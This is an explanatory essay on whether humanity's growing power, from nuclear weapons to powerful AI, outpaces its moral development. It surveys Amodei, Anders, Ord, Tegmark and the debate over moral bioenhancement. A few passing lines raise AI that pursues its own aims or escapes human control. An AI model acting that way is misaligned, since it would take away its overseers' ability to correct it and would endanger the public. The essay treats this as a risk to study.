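# Would superintelligence or a global catastrophe outpace human moral development? The question of time to prepare

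## What does it mean to say that power outruns moral development?

Many writers have argued that humanity gains dangerous powers faster than it gains the moral judgement and institutions to handle them. The argument took its modern form in the first years after Hiroshima, when it was about the nuclear bomb. A prominent recent version is about artificial intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), one of the people building it, wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it".

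Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks readers to imagine a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million such minds has just appeared. The adviser would worry about what the new country wants, whether terrorists could hire its people, whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power, what it would do to jobs and wealth, and what else might follow from a century of progress in a decade. Only the first worry concerns an AI with its own aims. In the others, the AI does roughly what people ask, and the harm comes from what they ask for and from laws and economies that aren't ready. Amodei thinks such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably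 further, and that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. He has a commercial stake in the technology, and he includes AI companies, his own among them, in the list of actors to worry about.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Amodei's "powerful AI" is near the lower end of that range. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord used a stricter definition of transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and would at least double scientific progress. Ord also warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people use each of these terms differently, so two forecasters may seem to disagree about a date when they mean different systems.

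An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. He excludes temporary disasters, even a new dark age.

### What each writer thought was lagging

The German philosopher Günther Anders, who fled the Nazis and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, called the mismatch the "Promethean gap". His book on it appeared in German in 1956 and in English, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, only in 2025. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, sets out the four forms that Anders gave the gap: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body. The hydrogen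 bomb was his main example. Someone who kills one man can picture the victim and repent, but nobody can mourn a million people. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), Anders concluded that the size of a crime makes it easier to commit, because nothing triggers the inhibitions that would normally stop a killer. He thought that moral imagination lags behind power, and he wanted people to stretch it by deliberate exercise, though he admitted that this might not work.

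Anders held that the gap affects everyone, whatever their rank. Dawsey, writing in a socialist magazine, objects that focusing on a failing common to the whole species draws attention away from who owns the technology and who profits from it. This objection applies to most later versions of the idea too. Amodei's essay gives it some support, since he blames the trillions of dollars a year at stake for the difficulty of passing even simple safety measures.

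The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to build the hydrogen bomb, traced the problem to political organisation instead. *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) argues that industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology for a century and a half by expanding over more territory and into larger political units. Human reaction times and habits are more or less fixed, so faster machines mainly let people do bigger things in the same time, over a wider area, rather than the old things in less time. By the 1950s that area was nearly the whole planet, but governments were still national. Von Neumann denied that accidents or human errors had caused the crisis, and he did not think that banning particular inventions would end it. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that an authority strong enough to enforce a ban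 everywhere could exist only if the nations had already settled their quarrels.

Amodei's title comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In his 1978 article *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Sagan suggested that a single radio message from another civilisation would be precious whatever it contained, because the senders would have lived through "technological adolescence". He thought humans lacked control over themselves. In his television series *Cosmos*, he said that evolution had left them with dangerous tendencies towards aggression, submission to leaders and hostility to outsiders, but that they also had compassion and intelligence. The metaphor of adolescence is more hopeful than the evidence for it. Adolescents usually grow up, but as Sagan pointed out, humans know the history of only one civilisation, their own, and do not know how it ends.

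In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) uses the image of a race instead. He argues that societies used to gain wisdom from their mistakes: they invented fire and then the fire extinguisher, the car and then the seat belt. Wisdom could lag behind technology because it caught up when people needed it. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and very strong AI, the first mistake may leave no chance to learn from it, so what is missing is foresight. Ord argues that humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight" together. His broader claim is easy to accept but rather hard to test, since almost any failure could count as a lack of wisdom.

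### Three kinds of moral development

Moral development can mean improvement in people's moral motives and judgement, in widely shared moral views, or in the institutions that act on those views. The writers above switch between these meanings, which matters because one kind of improvement can happen without the others.

An individual can judge well even when institutions fail. Ord describes the Soviet submarine B-59, which US warships were trying to force to the surface with warning charges on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The crew had no radio contact, the temperature inside had passed 45 degrees, and some men had fainted. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough to fire without approval from Moscow.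 By chance, B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded the captain to back down. Savitsky had said, "We will not disgrace our Navy", and most moral codes count that kind of loyalty as a virtue, so it would be wrong to call him simply wicked.

Institutions can also lag behind shared views. Amodei observed in January 2026 that the American public was very worried about AI, but that the worry had not yet changed policy. Von Neumann had noticed that people all over the world wanted to abolish war, but he doubted that the wish would achieve much. In *Our Technological Adolescence*, a commentary added to *Cosmos* ten years after its release, Sagan was glad that protecting the global environment had become a widely accepted duty, but found the steps taken against ozone loss and greenhouse warming "too small and too slow".

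Institutions can also improve while motives stay the same. Tegmark notes that evolution gave people compassion and other traits that help them cooperate, and that when technology made those traits inadequate, people added laws and economic systems. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine is safer without having become a better person. Good individual conduct can also produce bad collective results. Anders described weapons projects in which each specialist does a small job conscientiously and the combined result is monstrous. Tegmark describes this kind of problem as a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone although everyone would be better off if all changed together. One of his examples is overfishing, which an enforceable quota might stop even if greater kindness among fishermen did not.

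So no single level of goodness makes a society safe. From here on, "moral maturity" means the level of moral development at which a society can hold a given power without a serious risk of ruin. A society may be mature enough for cars but far from mature enough for hydrogen bombs.

### Superintelligence and global catastrophe

Superintelligence would be a sudden gain in power, and some of that power might be used to help moral development catch up. Amodei hopes that people can use AI they trust to foresee later problems in the transition and to restructure markets once machines can do all the work, though he says this is not guaranteed. It also depends on the transition starting well, because an AI that has escaped control or serves a dictator will not help other people develop morally.

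A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would bring no help. People already have, or will soon have, the power to cause either, and a bad enough one would leave nobody able to learn from it. Most would not be that bad, and survivors might well learn from them, but only after terrible losses. Institutions can lag behind these powers. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers of made-to-order genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal rule required them to screen for such sequences. The two threats also overlap, since Amodei fears that AI will guide a person of ordinary ability through making a pathogen.

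### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. Humanity's power, including its power to do harm on a global scale, is growing fast.
2. Moral development is slow by comparison.
3. The gap between the two creates existential risk.
4. The time left is too short to close the gap by ordinary means, such as education, public debate, law reform and learning from mistakes.

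If all four hold, people must find a faster way to improve morally, slow the growth of their power, or live with a serious chance of ruin.

The first two premises compare speeds that have no common unit, since people can count warheads or computer chips but have no agreed measure of moral development. Speed alone is also not dangerous, because a society that improves slowly may still be good enough for the powers it has. The argument therefore depends more on the third premise than the picture of a race suggests. Defenders of that premise have to say what maturity a given power requires and then show that people fall short of it.

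The first premise would fail if dangerous capabilities levelled off, or if defences grew as quickly as the means of attack. Forecasts of runaway power have a mixed record. Von Neumann expected people to intervene in the climate on a vast scale within a few decades, and thought energy might be free by then. Amodei grants that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. He sees some hope that defence can keep up with attack in computer security, but much less in biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccination has to be organised. But even if all invention stopped, the existing nuclear arsenals would remain.

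A critic can refute the second premise just by showing that the kind of moral development the danger requires can keep pace. Evidence that human nature has not changed since the Stone Age does not settle the matter, because institutions may compensate, nor does evidence of kinder attitudes if they never affect policy. In at least one recent case, people have considered the dangers of a technology before it existed. In 2024, as Amodei recounts, a group of prominent scientists warned against research towards "mirror life", organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those of all existing life, which might be indigestible to everything on Earth. In their report, they judged that such bacteria could plausibly be one to a few decades away. But issuing a warning is easier than maintaining a prohibition, and the case will be stronger evidence if nobody ever makes mirror organisms.

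The third premise could fail in two ways. First, morally mediocre societies may manage to survive anyway. The "most hopeful answer", von Neumann wrote, is that the species has met similar tests before and seems to have an inborn ability to survive them. This is weak evidence, because the earlier tests could not have killed everyone, and a species that had died out in such a test could not look back on it. Second, the danger may be real but result from a lack of technical knowledge rather than a moral shortfall. Amodei says that training an AI is more like growing something than building it, and that the results are hard to predict. A developer with excellent motives, under excellent laws, might still lose control of a system because nobody knew how to prevent it, although better institutions could give engineers more time to find out. Tegmark and Ord avoid this objection by speaking of wisdom,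 which covers knowledge as well as morals. This makes their version easier to defend, but less clearly a claim about moral development.

The fourth premise depends on how much time is left, and people who accept the rest of the argument give estimates that differ by a factor of about a hundred. Ord wrote in 2020 of a test lasting the next few centuries, Tegmark of centuries or even decades, and Amodei of a few years. Much of the disagreement is about AI timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take AI to reach a stated level, best given as probability distributions. Ordinary means might be enough given three hundred years, even if they would be hopeless in three. The premise would fail if the long estimates are right, if laws and customs can change much faster under pressure than they usually do, or if AI itself speeds up the learning. A long AI timeline is less reassuring about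 nuclear war, which needs no further invention and could happen in any year.

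## Are human beings by nature unfit for the power they now hold?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have made the best-known argument that people fall short of the moral maturity their power requires, first in a 2008 paper and then at greater length in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The argument is mainly about moral motives. They claim that people often know what they ought to do about distant dangers but don't care enough to do it. They trace this weakness to human evolution, and they think people may need drugs, genetic changes or brain devices to correct it.

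### The evolutionary argument

*Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), a magazine article drawn from the book, starts from the fact that for most of their history humans lived in groups of no more than about 150. Natural selection fitted their feelings to that life. People care most about family and friends, mistrust strangers and give the distant future little weight. They feel guilty about harm they cause individually, but much less about harm they fail to prevent or cause as part of a crowd. These feelings worked well enough in a village but work badly for carbon dioxide emissions, where billions of people each add an undetectable amount and most of the victims are far away or not yet born.

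In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that it is easier to do harm than good. A driver could plough into a crowd on any day, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many lives. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which removing a single card can bring down. The most extreme case is what they call "ultimate harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. No act can guarantee worthwhile life forever, because someone who stops a doomsday bomber today saves the world only until the next bomber or asteroid. Ultimate harm is narrower than existential catastrophe, which would include human extinction even if other animals went on living good lives.

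The bioethicist John Harris thinks the claim about harm is false. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he recalls Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people aboard. That took about as long as a mass shooting and saved far more people than most mass shootings kill. Vaccines have saved millions. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare, and that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, whereas attackers could release the virus in the world's major airports much faster.

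The driving example proves less than it seems to. Chances to save lives are rare because threats are rare, so their rarity doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would win once an attack begins, which is the comparison that matters for human survival. The house of cards is a better argument on that question, because defenders have to close every gap to stop an attacker who needs only one.

The rest of the argument concerns technology. In the middle of the twentieth century a few states gained the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century "perhaps millions" of people will gain it, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. This prediction is the most speculative step in the argument, and much depends on it.

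### The arithmetic of misuse

Suppose N people can each destroy the world, and each would choose to do so with probability p over some period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People able to destroy the world | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 2 million | p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
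| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 99% | 10% |

Increasing the number of people with access from a thousand to a million raises the risk of ruin from negligible to more likely than not, even if nobody becomes morally worse. Halving p would be an extraordinary moral achievement, but with a million people it would still leave a 39% chance of ruin, and doubling the number of people with access would cancel the reduction.

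The formula also overstates the benefit of moral improvement by giving everyone the same p. If instead a hundred of the million each have a 1% chance of acting and the others have none, the overall risk is still 63%, but making the other 999,900 people kinder changes nothing. Raising average goodness does little against a danger that comes from the worst few. A treatment that made a random 90% of people perfectly safe would cut the risk to about 10%, but the people who refused it would not be a random group. This explains why Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008, in a passage that Harris quotes, that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Harris answers that, on their own reasoning, one malevolent person who escaped treatment would still be a serious danger.

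These figures are high partly because they assume that people act independently and that nobody intervenes. If people acted only in blocs of a hundred, a million people would make up ten thousand blocs, and if each bloc had a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt, the risk would be 1%. Imitation could instead raise the risk, if one attempt inspired others. Police who stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would cut the risk from 63% to 1%, the same reduction as making everybody a hundred times less likely to try. The vulnerable world hypothesis starts from this point about policing and holds that some inventions would bring ruin unless states could police everyone.

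Harris adds that malice is only part of the danger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned of "global village idiots" able to cause a disaster by mistake. Kindness does not prevent mistakes. Persson and Savulescu accept this and say they meant only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger. The arithmetic does not prove that it is necessary, because good policing, or keeping the weapons out of most people's hands, could have the same effect.

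### Why they do not trust voters

Governments could restrict weapons or cut emissions if voters demanded it, but Savulescu and Persson expect voters to be as short-sighted as everyone else. A politician who proposed measures tough enough to slow climate change would be unlikely to win a second term. Some defenders of democracy cite the jury theorem, which holds that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost always right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Savulescu and Persson reply that if shared biases leave each voter right only 49% of the time, the same theorem implies that the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

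The reversal still assumes that voters err independently, which is the theorem's weakest assumption. Real voters take their opinions from parties, newspapers and one another, so a campaign or a bad summer can shift millions of them together.

Persson and Savulescu therefore conclude that scientists should urgently seek methods of moral bioenhancement, which means improving people's moral motives by biomedical means such as drugs or genetic modification. They want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They infer that both have a biological basis from their evolutionary origins, from similarities between identical twins, and from evidence that women are on average more empathetic than men. They argue that moral education has achieved little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, though that depends on how one reads the history of reform. They suspect that technological progress has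 been for the worse overall since people acquired the means of ultimate harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still want science to continue, because it is needed to develop moral bioenhancement.

### Freedom and reason

Harris's most famous objection is that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also abolish virtue. He cites *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and takes the line to mean that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even though causes determine what they do, a treated person is as free as a naturally decent one, who also finds cruelty unthinkable. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, they argue, then no treatment can fully determine it either. The second argument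 is too quick, because a strong enough treatment might remove whatever indeterminacy people now have.

Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every mind and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they do not expect anyone to build it, and they distinguish such devices from moral enhancement because blocking a decision does not improve a motive. They still defend it, arguing that people would keep nearly all their freedom, including the freedom to cheat on their taxes, and that the freedom to torture a child is worth very little.

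A drug that strengthened sympathy would leave people free, but some of them would still be dangerous. To bring the risk from the misuse calculation's million potential destroyers close to zero by changing minds alone, a treatment would have to make the act all but impossible for every one of them. Harris's objection is therefore weak against the mild treatments that scientists might develop, but much stronger against any treatment powerful enough to reduce the risk that far.

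Harris also holds that moral improvement comes chiefly through reason. He argues that racial prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, and that a century of education, public disapproval and law has greatly reduced it without drugs. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but they think tolerance is often a façade, citing Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also note that Harris himself calls people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Because knowledge does not cure weakness of will, they think something must also strengthen people's motivation to do what is right.

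Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, objects that making people more motivated to be moral is different from improving morality. Stronger motivation helps people act on bad convictions as well as good ones. Kudlek (2022), reviewing the debate in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, notes that suicide bombers can be altruistic, and many believe they are doing their duty. Persson and Savulescu reply that they would enhance people's capacity to feel sympathy when there is reason to, and that sound judgement has to guide it. That is sensible, but the drug then depends on the education it was supposed to supplement.

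### How far moral concern can stretch

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell challenge the evolutionary premise. They accept that human morality evolved in small competing groups but deny that evolved traits have to be rigid. They use the example of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders works similarly. It develops when people grow up among signs that once meant danger from other groups, such as disease, scarcity and violence, or when others teach them to believe in such a danger. Where these signs are absent, concern can spread to strangers. A rigidly tribal species would have lost the benefits of long-distance trade, alliances and marriage between groups.

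They cite Britain's costly abolition of the slave trade and then of slavery, and legal limits on animal experiments, as evidence that concern has spread. They also note that developed democracies almost never fight each other, though scholars dispute why. Their remedies are economic security, the rule of law, vaccination and better ways of spreading true beliefs. They think much American opposition to climate policy comes not from indifference to future people but from false beliefs about the science, which no pill could correct.

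Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" and warn that harsh conditions can undo it, as can propaganda that persuades people they face such conditions. If they are right, a pandemic or a nuclear war would do moral as well as physical damage, and survivors would have to learn from the disaster under conditions that make people tribal.

In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, a reply to an earlier statement of this theory, Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue that the flea model explains only a fragment of human moral psychology. Nepotism flourishes in palaces, where nobody is short of anything. People neglect their own future selves, who pose no threat to them. One suffering child in plain view can move people as much as a crowd can. Most people also feel less responsible for what they allow than for what they do. Persson and Savulescu also doubt that official morality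 reflects real motives, since an EU treaty requires "full regard" for the welfare of animals while EU farms breed and kill billions of them for food.

Buchanan and Powell respond to some of Persson and Savulescu's objections in their book. They point out that organisations have rules against nepotism, liability law makes companies think about later harms, and a well-designed constitution restrains short-sighted majorities. Persson and Savulescu doubt all institutional remedies because in a democracy voters must first elect politicians who propose them. This is a real difficulty, but it is no reason to prefer biomedical treatment, which voters would also have to accept.

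Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress*, gives a better argument for Persson and Savulescu's side, which is that showing morality is flexible does not show that ordinary methods will change it enough. Abolition was slow and met violent resistance, including a civil war in the United States. He recommends pursuing both technological and traditional methods. By then the two sides were already fairly close. Persson and Savulescu had called their proposal "cautious" and saw biomedical means as one likely part of a wider effort, while Buchanan and Powell were willing to keep such means as an option. They still disagree about which methods should take priority, and the answer may depend on the danger. Buchanan and Powell's remedies suit problems such as war and the neglect of distant people, where the attitudes of whole populations matter. They offer less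 protection against a lone attacker, since a tolerant and prosperous society can still contain a hundred people who would destroy it.

### Who would treat whom?

If people are too flawed to handle modern technology, they may also be too flawed to choose and administer a technology for improving themselves morally. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, Andersson argues that policies designed before people are treated would carry the designers' defects, while treating people first would require a trustworthy institution that does not yet exist. If people are already good enough to run the programme well, it is unclear why they need it.

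Savulescu and Persson concede that this "bootstrapping problem" is uncomfortable. In its purely logical form, the argument is too strong, because it would also rule out moral education, which imperfect parents and teachers carry out every day. One reader who replied to Andersson made this point and added that people may usually judge well and fail only occasionally, but catastrophically. If so, they could use their good judgement to guard against their lapses, as they do when they write laws.

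The practical objection is harder to answer. Buchanan and Powell observe that dictatorships, theocracies and terrorist groups would all have to take empathy pills or select their embryos, even though they have the attitudes the pills are meant to cure. Getting them to do so would take international unity and strong enforcement. A world that could manage this would already have the institutions that Persson and Savulescu think ordinary culture is too weak to produce.

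Another reader of Andersson's post suggested that enhancement could spread voluntarily. Employers might prefer enhanced police officers, doctors and teachers, so people would take the treatment to get jobs, and it would also change how they voted and raised children. A third reader doubted this, because an employer who asks for morality may really want loyalty. Voluntary uptake could still help with climate change, where a shift in the average voter is valuable, but it would do much less to stop someone planning to release a virus.

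### What experiments have shown

Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, searched the literature up to January 2016 and found 48 relevant studies. The experimenters applied either magnetic pulses or a weak electric current through the scalp, and usually compared the results with those of a sham treatment. Most studies targeted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control.

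Several used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Knoch and colleagues (2006) gave people 15 minutes of slow magnetic pulses over the right side of this region, and acceptance of unfair offers rose by 35%. In a 2008 experiment, it rose by 21% with ten minutes of electric current. The players still judged the offers unfair but were less willing to give up money to punish them. So stimulation can change what people do without changing what they think is right, which is roughly the effect that Persson and Savulescu hope for. It is unclear whether it made anyone more moral, since people can put up with unfairness out of patience or weakness.

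Ruff and colleagues (2013) found that a current meant to excite the right prefrontal cortex increased giving by 33.5% when the other player could retaliate, but reduced it when the other player could not. The subjects apparently became more sensitive to social expectations rather than more generous.

Results on aggression and prejudice look better, but they are not consistent. Researchers often report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. Dambacher and colleagues (2015) applied a current for 12.5 minutes and reduced unprovoked aggression with a d of 1.5, but only in men. In a second experiment, the same group applied the current for 22 minutes with a different placement and found no effect on aggression. Riva and colleagues (2015) stimulated people for 20 minutes and found less aggression after social exclusion,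 with a d of 0.62. Sellaro and colleagues (2015) reduced racial bias on a timed association test, with a d of 0.99.

These effects are large for such small interventions, and they deserve some suspicion. Darby and Pascual-Leone warn that journals favour positive results, so their review probably under-reports failures. The experimenters measured behaviour in games and questionnaires, during a session or after it, which doesn't show a lasting change of character. A single intervention can also have several effects, some of them unwanted. Inhibiting the right prefrontal region makes people less inclined to punish wrongdoers and more inclined to lie. Darby and Pascual-Leone conclude that modest, voluntary improvement is probably possible, but that no such technique is likely to change behaviour enough to justify making it compulsory.

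Drugs have a similar problem. Oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust and generosity, was an early hope, but according to Buchanan and Powell, its good effects tend to vanish when rival groups are involved, and it may sharpen hostility to outsiders. By 2017 Persson and Savulescu agreed that no existing drug would bring people's concern for strangers closer to their concern for friends. They hoped that future treatments would strengthen concern in general and that education would direct it. Their clearest example of a treatment that works is hormonal castration, which reduces paedophiles' sex drive and their risk of offending but does not increase altruism.

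### Whether the remedy could come in time

In 2011 Persson and Savulescu admitted that discovering and applying moral bioenhancement would take "quite possibly too much time". Harris says that scientists have to perfect the treatment, everyone has to receive it, and then people have to wait even longer to find out whether it works. Even a hundred quiet years would be weak evidence of success, because if the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 37% chance of getting through a century unharmed with no treatment at all. Genetic selection adds another delay, because decades would pass before a child born from a selected embryo could hold office or run a laboratory.

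Harris also accused Persson and Savulescu of wanting to postpone cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements to memory, attention and reasoning, until moral enhancement was ready. In the meantime, people would die for lack of discoveries that cleverer scientists could have made. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that such a delay would hold up moral enhancement as well. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended it and say they want both kinds of enhancement. But pursuing both carries a risk, because the science that might produce a moral drug also puts dangerous techniques within more people's reach. In the misuse calculation, doubling the number of people who can use those techniques cancels out halving p.

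Nuclear weapons have been ready for use for decades, so moral enhancement is already late for them. If dangerous power spreads over the next few centuries, as Ord's longer estimate allows, there may be time for slow research and voluntary uptake. If Amodei is right that powerful AI could be only a few years away, there is almost certainly not enough time. Fourteen years after the 2008 paper, Kudlek found virtually no consensus on any aspect of the proposal, including what would count as a moral enhancement. AI might speed up the search for a treatment, or help more directly by giving moral advice, but researchers would still have to test any drug on people, and people would have to agree to take it.

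## How quickly have morals and institutions changed in the past?

Persson and Savulescu believe that moral education has achieved little in 2,500 years. This is a strong form of the argument's second premise, that moral development is slow compared with the growth of power. The historical evidence is mixed. Everyday decency seems to have changed little in living memory, but shared views and laws have sometimes changed completely within a lifetime, and once or twice within about twenty years.

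### Measuring moral change

Anyone who measures moral progress has to choose a standard, and most people choose the standards of their own time, so history always seems to have been moving towards the present. The result also depends on what they count, because views can change without behaviour changing, and behaviour can improve in one area while it gets worse in another. Many countries treated minorities far better at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, but over the same period farmers moved billions of animals into factory farms.

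Most people think morality is getting worse. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) compiles 177 questions about moral change that pollsters asked more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. In 59 other countries, most people reported decline on 86% of questions.

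Mastroianni and Gilbert checked whether these people were right by using surveys about the present, which asked people whether others had treated them with respect the day before, whether anyone had mugged them in the past year, and whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If morality had been declining for decades, the answers should have got worse. Across 107 such questions, put to about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020, the year of the survey explained on average less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. Surveys of 7.4 million people elsewhere gave a similar result.

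Mastroianni and Gilbert think that two biases produce the illusion of moral decline. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look grim, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If they are right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well or times before they were born, and it did. Respondents thought that people in their own lives had improved since 2005, and they dated the start of the general decline to roughly the year they were born.

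The test for real change is not very sensitive. On a yes-or-no question, a steady rise from 45% to 55% over the whole period would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in individual answers. The surveys therefore rule out a collapse in everyday decency, but not a modest drift in either direction. They also mostly cover small courtesies, and a person can be polite without caring about biological weapons.

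The flat trend in ordinary kindness removes the fear that people are getting worse, but it doesn't count against the argument about power, because Persson and Savulescu would expect motives to stay level. Yet in the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and the historical records they cite show large falls in slaughter, slavery and murder over the last few centuries. If ordinary kindness stayed about the same during the later part of that period, much of the improvement must have come from changes in shared views and in law.

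### From campaign to law

The table gives the time from the start of an organised campaign to its main success. The older cases predate opinion polls, so their only firm date is that of the law.

| Reform | Campaign began | Success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on the slave trade | 1787 | 1807 | 20 |
| British ban on slavery | 1787 | 1833 | 46 |
| Votes for women, New Zealand | 1885 | 1893 | 8 |
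| Equal votes for women, Britain | 1866 | 1928 | 62 |
| Votes for women, United States | 1848 | 1920 | 72 |
| Votes for women, Switzerland | 1909 | 1971 | 62 |
| Same-sex marriage, US majority support | 1991 | 2011 | 20 |
| Same-sex marriage, US law | 1991 | 2015 | 24 |

The British campaign against the slave trade began with a committee of twelve men, nine of them Quakers, who met in London in May 1787. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. The campaign then stalled because the French Revolution, the revolt of enslaved people in what became Haiti, and war with France made reformers look like traitors. The committee did not meet between 1797 and 1804. The 1833 Act abolishing slavery forced most of the roughly 800,000 people it covered to keep working as "apprentices" until 1838. It gave £20 million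 to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. France's revolutionary government abolished colonial slavery earlier, in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted until 1848.

Women's suffrage took eight years in New Zealand and 62 in Switzerland, where only men could vote in the referendum needed to change the constitution. About two thirds of them voted no in 1959, but about two thirds voted yes twelve years later, so opinion can change quickly after a long delay. Countries that acted later could also copy the pioneers, and India's constitution of 1950 gave all adults the vote at once. There were reversals here too. New Jersey let women with property vote after the American Revolution but took the right away in 1807. Spain gave women the vote in 1931, but Franco's dictatorship then ended free elections for both sexes until 1977. In the American South, officials kept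 most Black women from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so for them the 72 years in the table should be 117.

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed faster than opinion on almost any other moral question pollsters have tracked. When Gallup first asked about it in 1996, 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise such marriages, and by 2011 the figure was 53%. Support rose by 1.7 percentage points a year, too fast to be explained only by younger people replacing older ones, so many people must have changed their minds. Three couples sued for the right to marry in Hawaii in 1991, but the law at first moved the other way. In 2004 voters in 13 states wrote bans into their constitutions, and the Supreme Court overrode all such bans only in 2015. Support reached 71% in 2022 and slipped to 68% by 2025, while among Republicans it fell from 55% to 41%.

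All these durations depend on the starting date. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery in 1688, and counting from then would add 99 years to the British figures. Americans had founded a lasting gay rights organisation by 1950, which as a starting date would give 65 years instead of 24.

The bigger problem is that the table includes only reforms that succeeded. Suppose ten campaigns start in the same year. Three win, after 20, 46 and 62 years, and the other seven have still not won after a century. A historian who studies only the winners will report an average of 43 years, though the typical campaign has gone a century without winning. Britain, for example, has had a peace society since 1816 and a vegetarian society since 1847, but people still fight wars and eat meat. Historians also tend to leave out successful movements that people now regret. Many educated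 reformers of the early twentieth century considered eugenics moral progress, and US states sterilised more than 60,000 people under the laws they promoted.

So shared moral views can change quickly. But the particular change a new danger requires may still come slowly, and a quick change may not be an improvement.

### Institutions facing new dangers

New technological dangers are a fairer test of how quickly institutions change, because each has a reasonably clear starting date and researchers don't have to choose only causes that succeeded.

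Governments began trying to control nuclear weapons within months of their first use. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the United States later offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. The Soviet Union objected, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. In 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not ban tests in the air, in space and under water until August 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima, and they continued testing underground after that.

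The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The first promise has held up better than the second. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. But the world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they held about 70,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In the misuse calculation, the treaty kept down the number of people able to cause ruin but did little about those who already could. The Cuban Missile Crisis came in 1962, before either agreement existed, so humanity got through the most dangerous stretch without them.

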